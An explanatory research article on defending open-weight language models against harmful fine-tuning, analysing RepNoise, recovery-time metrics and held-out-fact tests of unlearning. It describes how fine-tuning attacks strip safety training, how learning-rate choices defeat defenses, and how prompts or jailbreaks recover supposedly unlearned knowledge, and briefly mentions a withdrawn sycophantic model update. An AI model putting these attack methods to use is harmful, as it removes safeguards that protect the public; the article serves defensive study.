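# Immunizing models against harmful fine-tuning: removing information versus obstructing optimization

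## Harmful fine-tuning and the two ways to immunize a model

Model immunization techniques change an AI model before its release so that harmful fine-tuning, meaning later training toward harmful ends, fails or takes more effort. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Anyone who downloads the weights can change them.

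A developer that keeps its model's weights private can withdraw a bad version. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found it excessively sycophantic (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). But nobody can recall the copies of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. Altered copies of open-weight models are common. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face with tags indicating that someone had removed the safeguards (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026).

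### How fine-tuning works

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with text that the trainer wants the model to produce, and the loss measures the mismatch. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right token, averaged over the data. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 for that token, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

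The gradient of the loss tells the trainer, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up. Moving every weight a little the other way therefore lowers the loss. One such move is a step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. For a model with a single weight and the loss ½cθ², where c is the curvature (how fast the slope changes as the weight moves), each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηc. A learning rate of 1/c reaches the minimum in one step, a tiny one makes slow progress, and anything above 2/c overshoots by more each time, so training diverges. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, prove that with many weights and a bowl-shaped loss, a step is guaranteed to lower the loss if η is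 below 2 divided by the largest curvature. The most sharply curved direction therefore limits the learning rate for all the others.

Fine-tuning is this same procedure, started from a finished model instead of random weights. Each step normally uses a small batch of examples, and common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradient separately for each weight. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count both training all the weights and methods that need less compute, such as low-rank adapters (LoRA), as fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

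### Why safety training comes off so easily

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, and a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a demonstration that did so with ten adversarial examples and less than 20 cents of training through OpenAI's paid service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists an attack that used low-rank adapters to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model from Meta, for under 200 dollars.

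The reason seems to be that safety training changes so little. According to earlier evidence reviewed in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), most of its effect is in the first few tokens of the answer and in a small fraction of the model's neurons. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the same pattern, in which the safety-trained model's next-token probabilities further into an answer stay close to those of the model before safety training. Fine-tuning on ten examples can stop a model from opening its reply with a refusal, but it could not teach the model chemistry, so the knowledge of chemistry must already have been in the weights.

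Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe when the person training it means no harm. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) starts from the finding that fine-tuning on math problems breaks safety guardrails. It proposes that the first updates barely move the weights in the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the new task's loss gradually bends the training path into those directions.

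### The threat model

In the setting that immunization addresses, the defender acts only once, which *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) formalizes as a single intervention at time zero. The attacker then makes every choice, including the data, the loss, the optimizer, the learning rate, which weights to train and how long to train them. The attacker can also change the model's architecture. A serious test has to assume that the attacker knows which defense the developer used.

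A company that sells fine-tuning as a service is in a better position because it can filter its customers' data and inspect the finished model. Attacks through such services have also worked, but the problem is different because the defender can keep acting after release.

Attackers may want to remove a model's refusals or add a capability it never had. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI tried the second, more ambitious goal on its own model, gpt-oss. Its researchers used reinforcement learning (training by reward on attempted tasks) to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, with web browsing for the biology tasks. The resulting model still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" level of biological risk.

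The threat model excludes anyone who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch, because no change to released weights could stop them. The remaining attackers vary considerably in intent and skill. The *Limits* paper separates a "safety regime", in which the developer wants to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers. A defense that slows a careless user may do nothing against a determined one. Casper and colleagues write that attackers can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim can only be to make the work onerous. Enough training and enough data are separate conditions, and the case for each kind of immunization depends on which of them the attacker can meet.

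### Four conditions for an immunized model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, set out the conditions a defense would have to meet. The central one is resistance. The developer picks a measure of harmfulness and a ceiling the model must not pass. Strong resistance means the model stays under the ceiling however many training steps the attacker takes. Weak resistance means passing the ceiling takes at least some stated number of steps, ideally more than the attacker's budget allows.

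Resistance alone would be easy to achieve, since a model that outputs gibberish is highly resistant. Immunization therefore also requires stability, which means the immunized model must perform about as well as the original on harmless tasks. The paper adds that immunization should not make the model easier to attack by other means, such as jailbreak prompts.

Generalization is harder to test and probably matters more in practice. The developer will not have the attacker's examples, so a defense built on one set of harmful data has to hold against a different set. In the easier case, both sets come from the same domain, such as toxic text. In the harder case, the developer immunizes the model against toxic text and the attacker trains it on answers to harmful questions.

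The last condition, trainability, requires that the immunized model still learn harmless tasks in about as many steps as before. Rosati and colleagues call it optional because a model that nobody can train for anything is still protected. They want it anyway, because ordinary users would have good reason to break a defense that blocked harmless fine-tuning.

### Recovery time

To compare defenses, one needs an exact count of the steps. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define what they call the loss hitting time, referred to here as recovery time. Fix an attack 𝒜, which means fixing the trainable weights, the optimizer, the rule for the learning rate and the way of sampling data. Fix also a loss threshold ε on the attacker's dataset. Then

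$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \inf\{t \in \{0,1,2,\dots\} : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}$$

Recovery time is the first step at which the expected harmful loss is at or below the threshold, and it is infinite if the expected loss never gets that low. The expectation averages over the randomness in the attack. Experimenters often use a test score instead of the loss and count the steps until the score rises past a threshold.

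The attack belongs in the definition for good reason. In the same paper's one-weight example, with loss ½(θ − y)² and learning rate γ, each step multiplies the loss by (1 − γ)². Cutting the loss a hundredfold takes 22 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 4 steps at 0.5, from the same starting weight. A defender who tests a single slow setting can therefore report almost any number. The 2024 paper recommends trying learning rates all the way from too low for any learning to high enough to ruin the model. For a whole family of attacks, the recovery time is that of the fastest attack in it:

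$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) = \inf_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A})$$

If the threshold marks the point at which the model becomes harmful, strong resistance means that recovery time is infinite for every attack in the family, and weak resistance means that it has a guaranteed minimum. Recovery time counts only training updates, so any work the attacker does on the weights before training must be measured separately.

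Another measure is "relearn time", which the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes as the number of epochs (full passes over the data) a model needs to regain its old accuracy after an attempt to make it forget something. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, instead add up the excess loss over the entire relearning run. On their measure, a model whose loss stays near its starting value until the last moment scores higher than one whose loss drops most of the way immediately, even if both cross the threshold at the same step. Recovery time ignores that difference, but it better reflects how much training an attacker has to do.

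### A missing fact and a fact that trains badly

Suppose a developer wants to prevent anyone from extracting a safe's four-digit code from its model. Model A contains no information about the code, either because its training data never included it or because the developer erased it completely. When a user asks for the code, the model assigns equal probability to all 10,000 possible codes. Model B was trained on the code many times, and its weights still encode it. The developer trained model B to give the same even distribution, then adjusted the weights so that a gradient step at any ordinary learning rate either barely changes the model or ruins it.

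At release, the two models give identical answers. If an attacker who does not know the code fine-tunes model A on other material, no amount of training will make it produce the code, except by a lucky guess, because neither the weights nor the data contain it. An attacker who already knows the code can probably teach it to model A quickly, but learns nothing by doing so. An attacker who does not know the code can train model B on other safes whose codes are public, until it stops hiding the answer and outputs the secret code too. The only obstacle is that this training is slow, and a better optimizer or a change to the weights might remove that obstacle.

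Model A is a case of information removal. Real examples include filtering training data and RepNoise, which tries to erase harmful content from a model's internal activations. Model B is a case of optimization obstruction, as are real methods that manipulate the curvature of the harmful loss. Unlike a safe code, a missing fact in biology may be something a model can work out from other facts it has, or from a textbook that the attacker supplies. Developers also cannot always say which kind of defense they have built. For example, Nguyen and colleagues describe RepNoise and two related methods as ways to "erase or hinder" training on harmful knowledge.

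### Steps, data and computing power

Published results measure attacks in different units, which are easy to confuse. A step is one update of the weights using a batch of examples, so 10,000 examples in batches of 16 come to only 625 steps. Casper and colleagues observe that papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while independent testers find that the best defenses resist around several hundred steps. Part of that gap may come from the difference in units.

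The data budget is the number of different examples the attacker has and the information they contain. An attacker with 100 examples can still take 10,000 training steps by reusing them, but the steps after the first pass draw on no new information. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether harmful training data are hard enough to obtain to hold attackers back.

The computing power needed for fine-tuning depends on the number of steps, the size of the batch, the length of the examples and the size of the model. A thousand steps, each on 16 examples of 500 tokens, process 8 million tokens, whereas pretraining, the first and longest phase of a model's training, processes trillions. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defense that multiplies recovery time by a hundred may still add only a few dollars to the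 attacker's bill.

An attacker with unlimited steps can update the released weights indefinitely, reuse the same data any number of times, and start over with another learning rate when a run fails. Taken literally, this implies unlimited computing power, but only for training on the data the attacker already has. It doesn't include new examples, a textbook, or the trillions of tokens needed to build a rival model from scratch. This limit hardly matters for model B, because the code is already in its weights, but it is decisive for model A, where that knowledge is missing. However, the 2024 paper assumes an attacker with enough data to reach "meaningful harmful performance", and that data may supply the missing knowledge.

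### The two benchmarks

The experiments repeatedly use two tests. WMDP-Bio measures how accurately a model answers multiple-choice biology questions, which serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. BeaverTails supplies harmful questions on subjects such as animal abuse and criminal activity, and testers score how harmful the model's answers are after an attack.

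Rosati and colleagues attacked an unimmunized Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The table gives the number of steps, averaged over three runs, until the score on each test passed 60%.

| Learning rate | WMDP-Bio | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | 293 |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 96 |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 76 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 63 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 40 |

With no defense in place, the learning rate alone changes the recovery time by a factor of seven to nine. The WMDP-Bio column also makes the attack look somewhat more effective than it is, because the model already answered 48% of the questions correctly before the attack and had only 12 points to gain. A higher score after fine-tuning can come from knowledge already in the weights, knowledge in the attacker's data, or merely practice with the test format, and the score alone doesn't show which.

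## Erasing harmful content from internal representations

Safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) introduced RepNoise to damage those abilities so that fine-tuning could not recover them. The survey by Li and colleagues therefore classifies it as a method that eliminates harmful features.

### Mutual information

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and passes them on. A text's activations are the model's representation of that text. Let X be the input text, Z its representation at some layer, and Y the text that should come next.

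The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain X is. If a user is about to ask one of four equally likely questions, H(X) is 2 bits. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once someone has seen Z:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

If the activations show only which pair of questions the input belongs to, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the activations look the same whatever the user asks, the mutual information is zero.

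The data processing inequality states that processing cannot create information. Layers that work only from Z cannot recover anything about X that Z has lost, so the model's output has at most I(X;Z) bits of information about the input. The network also computes Z from X alone, so Z cannot hold more information about the right continuation than it holds about the input:

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

Reducing I(X;Z) to zero on harmful text would therefore leave the later layers with no information about the input. But the inequality only gives an upper bound. If a question carries 200 bits and picking the harmful answer requires 20 of them, a defense could remove the other 180 and leave all the information needed to pick that answer.

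### Why raising the loss is not enough

The simplest way to make a model worse at harmful text is gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on that text. This tends to damage the model's general language ability, so Rosati and colleagues combined it with ordinary training on harmless text. They used this combination, which they call adversarial loss, as a baseline.

A model can have a high loss on a task and still represent everything it needs to do the task. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and always gives the right answer a probability of 1%. Its loss is far higher than it would be if it guessed, yet swapping its answers would make it almost perfect. A change to the last layer alone can produce this high loss and leave every earlier representation unchanged.

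Something similar seems to have happened with adversarial loss. Rosati and colleagues compared weights layer by layer with those of a successfully attacked model. The differences were largest in the last layers for adversarial loss but were spread more evenly for RepNoise.

### The three-part loss

RepNoise adds a term that acts on the activations directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

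The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text. In the main experiments, that text consisted of refusals and other safe answers to the same questions that the harmful examples answered, so this term also works as extra safety training. The ascent term is the loss on the harmful answers, and it has a minus sign, so training increases it. This loss is computed at every layer by applying the model's output layer, which normally converts only the final activations into token probabilities, to each layer's activations. Because the loss can grow large enough to outweigh the other two terms, the implementation uses its logarithm.

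The noise term pushes the activations for harmful text toward Gaussian noise, in which each coordinate is drawn independently with mean zero and variance one. The term is defined as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the activations followed the noise distribution regardless of the text, they would carry no information about the text.

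The implementation replaces this divergence with an estimate called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs only samples. At each layer, it takes the activations z from a batch of harmful text, draws noise vectors n, and compares average similarities:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(n,n')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,n)]$$

The kernel k is close to 1 for two vectors near each other and close to 0 for distant ones. When activations resemble noise vectors as much as they resemble each other, the discrepancy is zero. RepNoise measures the discrepancy on the output of each layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes every token position separately, and averages over the layers. A mask excludes the question's tokens, which the harmful and harmless examples share, because the model must still understand a harmful question to refuse it.

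The noise term can make harmful activations look random as a group without making them independent of the text. The estimate compares a batch of activations with a batch of noise, and a batch can look like noise even when each member still identifies its text. Messages encrypted with a good cipher, for example, look random until someone applies the key. A network in normal use also produces the same activations every time it reads the same text, so the activations for one given text are a single point and cannot follow a Gaussian distribution.

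It may be impossible to reduce the mutual information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in standard language models with random initial weights, the probability that two different prompts produce the same final state is zero, and that it stays zero after any finite number of gradient steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no collisions. Their algorithm reconstructed 20-token prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without error. If every text has its own activations, then I(X;Z) equals H(X), its maximum.

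The proof does not strictly cover RepNoise, because it assumes the usual training loss and concerns the full hidden state, whereas RepNoise adds noise only to what each MLP contributes to that state. However, a transformer's residual connections add a layer's input back to its output, so information can bypass a noisy MLP. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the hidden states determine the input, but computing it efficiently is difficult. RepNoise probably makes harmful information harder to use without destroying it.

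Mutual information between activations and text is also a poor measure of a model's knowledge. Suppose users ask a model for the codes of a thousand different safes. If its activations Z record which safe the user asked about, they contain full information about the code, because the safe determines the code. This is true even if none of the codes were in the model's training data. The knowledge that connects safes to codes is in the weights, which Rosati and colleagues explicitly do not count as representations.

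### The theorem behind RepNoise

The formal argument for RepNoise begins with the attacker's training run. Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, treat training as a noisy descent and derive the probability that it carries a network from weights w₀ to weights w_f in a given time:

$$p(w_f,t_f \mid w_0,t_0) = e^{-\frac{1}{2D}[U(w_f)-U(w_0)]}\int_{w_0}^{w_f} e^{-\frac{1}{2D}\int_{t_0}^{t_f}\left(\frac{1}{2}\dot{w}^2 + V(w)\right)dt}\,dw(t)$$

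U is the loss plus a penalty on large weights. D is the amount of noise, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. V depends on the gradient and the curvature along the path. The factor in front of the integral, the static potential, depends only on the loss at the two endpoints. The integral, which Achille and colleagues call reachability, sums over all paths between those endpoints, counting easier paths more heavily.

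Rosati and colleagues simplify this formula by dropping the noise and setting the curvature term to zero. Their theorem then states that the probability of reaching harmful weights is lowest for the starting weights that minimize I(X;Z) on harmful text. In the proof, low I(X;Z) implies low I(Z;Y), which implies a high loss on harmful text, which in turn implies a low probability of reaching harmful weights.

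In the theory, removing information is therefore a way to obstruct optimization. The paper aims to minimize the chance that training arrives at harmful weights, and proposes to do this by erasing information. Its definition of success fits this approach, since it requires only weak resistance.

The proof has serious gaps. One step relies on the claim that a higher loss means a lower I(Z;Y), but the yes-or-no model with swapped answers is a counterexample. The last step treats a higher starting loss as lowering the static factor, but U(w₀) enters the exponent with a plus sign, so a higher starting loss raises it. Achille and colleagues likewise treat a large drop in loss as favorable to learning the new task.

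Larger gradients could in principle make up for this by lowering the reachability factor. In the full formula, however, the changes in the static and reachability factors cancel exactly for a path that runs straight downhill, because the squared gradient added up over time equals the total drop in loss. This leaves only the curvature term, which RepNoise's simplified formula omits and optimization obstruction methods manipulate. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the omitted term may play a major role and leave it to future work.

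### The original experiments

The first results were impressive, whatever the status of the theorem. Rosati and colleagues immunized the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-chat with one pass over 10,000 pairs of harmful and safe answers to questions from BeaverTails. They then attacked it with one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples. The paper gives two batch sizes, so the larger attack took either 1,250 or 2,500 steps. A separate classifier, trained on human labels, scored the answers to unseen harmful questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

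The table shows harmfulness before the attack and after it, for two of the three learning rates in the main comparison.

| Defense | Before | 1,000 examples, rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, rate 0.00003 | 1,000 examples, rate 0.00008 | 10,000 examples, rate 0.00008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
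| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

With 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.00003, the undefended model reached 0.74 and the RepNoise model 0.12. Extra safety training gave no protection. The results were similar when the attacker trained the model to continue toxic text. At the middle learning rate, 0.00006, the undefended model reached 0.74 and the RepNoise model 0.05.

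These attacks used the same examples as the defense, which is the best case for the defender. To test generalization, the researchers withheld five categories of harm from the defense, including crime and violence, and attacked with 1,000 examples from one withheld category at a time. At the highest learning rate, the undefended model scored between 0.74 and 0.80 and the RepNoise model between 0.00 and 0.14. Randomly assigning 5,000 examples to the defender and 5,000 different ones to the attacker also made little difference.

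The RepNoise model remained trainable on harmless tasks. The researchers chose five tasks that the original model performed poorly on, such as turning a description of a video game into a structured record, and measured how many words of the output matched the correct answer. On the video game task, training raised the score from 0.19 to 0.83 for the original model and from 0.20 to 0.83 for the RepNoise model. The two models' final scores were also nearly equal on the other four tasks. However, after harmless training on one of the tasks, a later attack raised the RepNoise model's harmfulness score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without that training, so harmless training may weaken the defense.

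Stability was good on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, where scores fell by at most two points out of 100. But the model became more reluctant to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. It fully answered 71% of them, down from 88%, and partially refused 17%, up from 4%.

The row for random weights is a useful test of information removal, because a network with random weights contains no information, harmful or otherwise. Rosati and colleagues included it to see how fast a model would learn harmful text from scratch, but dismissed it as a poor control because such a network simply imitates the training data. Training on 10,000 examples still raised its harmfulness score to 0.86. If RepNoise had only deleted harmful content, the same examples should have been able to restore similar content. They raised the RepNoise model's score only to 0.12, so something in its weights must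 have been hindering the training.

### Was the content gone or hidden?

Rosati and colleagues conjecture that RepNoise works by removing harmful information at every depth of the network. They tested this in several ways, and each result should be compared with what we would expect if the information were still there but hard to reach.

In one test they froze some of the layers while applying RepNoise. Freezing the upper third made almost no difference. With layers 10 to 20 frozen, the 10,000-example attack at a learning rate of 0.00003 reached 0.55. With the first ten layers frozen, even a 1,000-example attack reached 0.73, well above the 0.47 of the undefended model. The defense clearly depends on the early layers, but this doesn't establish that it removes the harmful content. A defense that only hid the content would also depend on them, for instance by having them recognize harmful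 text and scramble what they pass on.

One of the freezing results is also odd. Freezing only the last layer let the 10,000-example attack reach 0.67, whereas freezing a block of twelve layers that included the last one held the attack to 0.13. The simplest explanation is that results vary a lot between runs.

The researchers also applied the model's output layer to the activations at each depth and measured how likely it made 100 harmful texts. Adversarial loss lowered those probabilities mainly near the end of the network, while RepNoise lowered them throughout, as would be expected if the content had been removed. However, the ascent term had trained the model to lower these same probabilities at every layer, so the result is little evidence about whether the content survives in a form that the output layer does not decode, as in the case of the swapped answers.

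In a plot of the activations along their two main directions of variation, harmful texts had collapsed into a much smaller region. This looked similarly promising, but the activations have thousands of dimensions, and the plot doesn't show what remains in the others.

The most direct evidence came from linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, used here to classify question-answer pairs as harmful or harmless. Probe accuracy was significantly lower on a RepNoise model than on the original model or one trained with adversarial loss. But that RepNoise model was an early version, with the weight β set to 4. For the version in the main results, with β set to 0.001, average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than for the original model, and the difference was not statistically significant.

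The model that had measurably lost information was easier to attack. In the ablation study, the strongest attack in the table brought that model (β = 4) to 0.65, but it brought the β = 0.001 model, which had lost almost no information that the probe could detect, to only 0.12. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that RepNoise resists attacks because information is missing.

A linear probe can miss information that a more complicated function would find, and Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a failed probe is never evidence that the information is absent. This probe also tests only whether activations reveal that a text is harmful, which a model needs to know in order to refuse, and not whether the model has harmful knowledge. When an attack made the undefended model comply instead of refusing, the probe's accuracy did not rise. Rosati and colleagues reasonably infer that the attack used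 information the model already had, but the result also means that the probe does not detect the switch from refusing to complying, which is the change that matters most.

Two other experiments in the appendices also count against removal as the explanation. When the researchers kept the noise term and dropped the ascent term, the defense stopped working. Training on 1,000 examples at the lowest learning rate brought the model to 0.77, against 0.47 with no defense. Yet the noise term is the one meant to minimize I(X;Z), which according to the theorem should make harmful weights hardest to reach. They suggest that noise alone may make representations more compact and so easier to learn from. The ascent term alone held up against weak attacks, but the strongest attack brought the model to 0.71, so the protection came from the two terms together.

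They also applied RepNoise to the plain Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. Its harmfulness score fell from 0.58 to 0.08, so it appeared to have forgotten how to produce harmful answers. After an attack with 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.00006, it scored 0.69, close to the undefended model's 0.73. If RepNoise erased harmful content, prior refusal training should not matter much. The settings may have been poorly suited to this model, but the result fits better with a defense that strengthens existing refusals and makes them hard to train away.

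### Where the defense fails

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the defense is fragile and depends heavily on its own training settings. Doubling the learning rate used for immunization, from 0.00002 to 0.00004, let the strongest attack in the table reach a score of 0.74, and immunizing for two passes instead of one let it reach 0.78. Changing the random seed from 42 to 7 raised the same attack's score from 0.11 to 0.75. They attribute this fragility to the size of what the method tries to randomize, which includes every activation of every token in every layer.

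The defense also worked on other models after a search for suitable settings. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and four of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models all stayed at or below 0.12. Some of the very low scores came from models that broke down during the attack and produced nonsense, which still thwarts the attacker but differs from staying fluent and continuing to refuse.

A stronger attack defeats RepNoise even under the best settings. With 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.0003, four times the highest in the main comparison, the model reached 0.74 and still wrote fluently. At a learning rate of 0.00008, a second pass over the same 10,000 examples was enough. The second pass added training steps but no new data, so the obstacle was at least partly training time. On a different test, WMDP-Bio, Rosati and colleagues later found in the *Limits* paper that RepNoise lasted only 30 to 40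 steps at all but the lowest learning rate.

The defense also has to cover the kind of data the attacker uses. Immunizing with BeaverTails questions did not protect against training on toxic text. After the weakest attack, the immunized model scored 0.63, compared with 0.40 for a model with no defense. More worryingly, the defense also failed on HEX-PHI, a set of 330 harmful questions that closely resembles BeaverTails but has somewhat different sources, formatting and categories. An attack with 100 HEX-PHI examples, reused 25 times (about 50 steps at the researchers' batch size), resulted in a score of 0.74. The same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples reached only 0.06.

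With so few examples, much of the content was probably still in the weights, and the defense had only stopped BeaverTails-style training from recovering it. Adding 230 other HEX-PHI examples to the immunization brought the score down to 0.01. A developer can therefore extend the protection, but must first guess the attacker's data distribution. According to the paper, a defender is unlikely to have data that overlap closely with the attacker's.

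The attack that comes closest to isolating hidden content used no harmful examples. It fine-tuned the models on ten harmless conversations in which the model plays an absolutely obedient assistant. GPT-4 then rated their answers to harmful questions from 1 (not harmful) to 5. The original model's rating rose from 1.02 to 4.2, and a RepNoise model's rose from 1.03 to 3.4. Rosati and colleagues count this lower rating as a successful defense. But because the training conversations were harmless, any harmful substance in the answers must have come from the model's own weights. This RepNoise model also had β set to 4, as did the model in which the probe had found a significant loss of information. The 3.4 might partly reflect eager answers with little in them. Questions about held-out facts can separate willingness from knowledge, which a judge's score cannot do.

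## Testing whether information has left the weights

RepNoise is one of many attempts at unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose specified knowledge. Researchers usually judge unlearning by the model's answers, but answers alone cannot distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that still stores it without outputting it.

### Why bad answers prove little

In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to three language models and then recovered many of the lost answers by changing only the prompt. The new prompts did not contain the answers, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

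A high loss is no better evidence, because changing the last layer alone can produce it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes the same argument about unlearning in information-theoretic terms. Failed probes are also weak evidence. RMU, a popular unlearning method, pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward a random direction. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes then perform poorly, but jailbreak prompts can still extract the knowledge.

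In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), Yang, Kim and colleagues looked for how unlearning hides knowledge by estimating how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of a forgotten answer. If unlearning erased the knowledge, the neurons that had supported the answer should support it less. With most methods, suppression from other neurons increased more than this support decreased, so unlearning had mainly suppressed the answer.

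### An exact definition of removal

Deeb and Roger define removal by imagining that the facts had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been 1949, the training data would have said so, and training would have produced slightly different weights. If unlearning truly removes the date, the weights afterwards should give no clue as to which year was correct. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Removal then means

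$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

This definition concerns the information that the weights contain about a fact. That is much closer to what an attacker wants to know than the information that activations contain about the input text, which is the subject of the theory behind RepNoise. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Measuring this information directly would take many training runs with different answers in the data, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

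### The held-out facts test

The developer chooses a set of facts that are independent of one another, has the model unlearn all of them, and splits them at random into two groups, T and V. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, and the tester scores it on V. Because the facts in V can't be inferred from those in T, any score on V above the guessing level must come from information still in the weights. Training on T can uncover V because the unlearning treated both groups alike, so undoing the suppression of one tends to undo it for the other.

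The facts in T must be independent of those in V. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that models can often reconstruct an unlearned fact by reasoning over related facts in several steps. If T contained those related facts, the model might deduce a right answer on V from them.

Suppose a developer unlearns 500 facts, tests each with a four-option question, and lets the attacker train on 400 of them. Before unlearning, the model's weights held 80 of the other 100 facts, and the model got 5 of the remaining 20 right by chance, for a score of 85%. After unlearning, it scores 25%, the same as chance.

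If the facts are really gone, the attacker's training may raise the score on the 400 training questions to 100%, but the score on the 100 held-out questions stays at 25%. The model has relearned 400 facts from the attacker's data without recovering any of the removed knowledge. A tester who scored all 500 questions together would count 425 right answers, or 85%, and could wrongly conclude that the knowledge had come back.

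If the unlearning only hid the facts, the same training might raise the held-out score to 70%. A model that knows 60 of the 100 facts and guesses on the other 40 would get 10 of the guesses right by luck, for a total of 70. The training would therefore have uncovered 60 of the 80 facts the model used to know.

### What Deeb and Roger found

They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts:

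- *Years* consists of major events of the 20th century and their dates.
- *MMLU* is a general knowledge test, which they divided into subject categories with little overlap.
- *WMDP-Deduped* is a version of the WMDP questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, without the near-duplicates.
- *Random Birthdays* pairs invented names with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

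Each test used 628 facts for T and 157 for V. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the facts to forget and ordinary training on other text), and training on incorrect answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and scoring used multiple-choice questions.

Deeb and Roger measured success by the recovery rate, the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For the three sets of facts the model had learned in pretraining, when unlearning was limited to a 5% loss of the model's other knowledge, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Allowing more damage hardly lowered the rate. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the accuracy on Years.

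The 88% somewhat overstates how much the attacker recovered because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 85%, as in the example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that about 83% of the known facts had come back. A model that had lost all of them would still have a recovery rate of 29% by guessing. The correction doesn't change the conclusion that these methods mostly hid the facts.

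Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise. They divided the data used for a RepNoise model into groups with little overlap, then fine-tuned the model with a wide range of learning rates and training lengths. It reached the same accuracy as the original model did after fine-tuning. RepNoise seems to have made the right training settings harder to find without removing the information.

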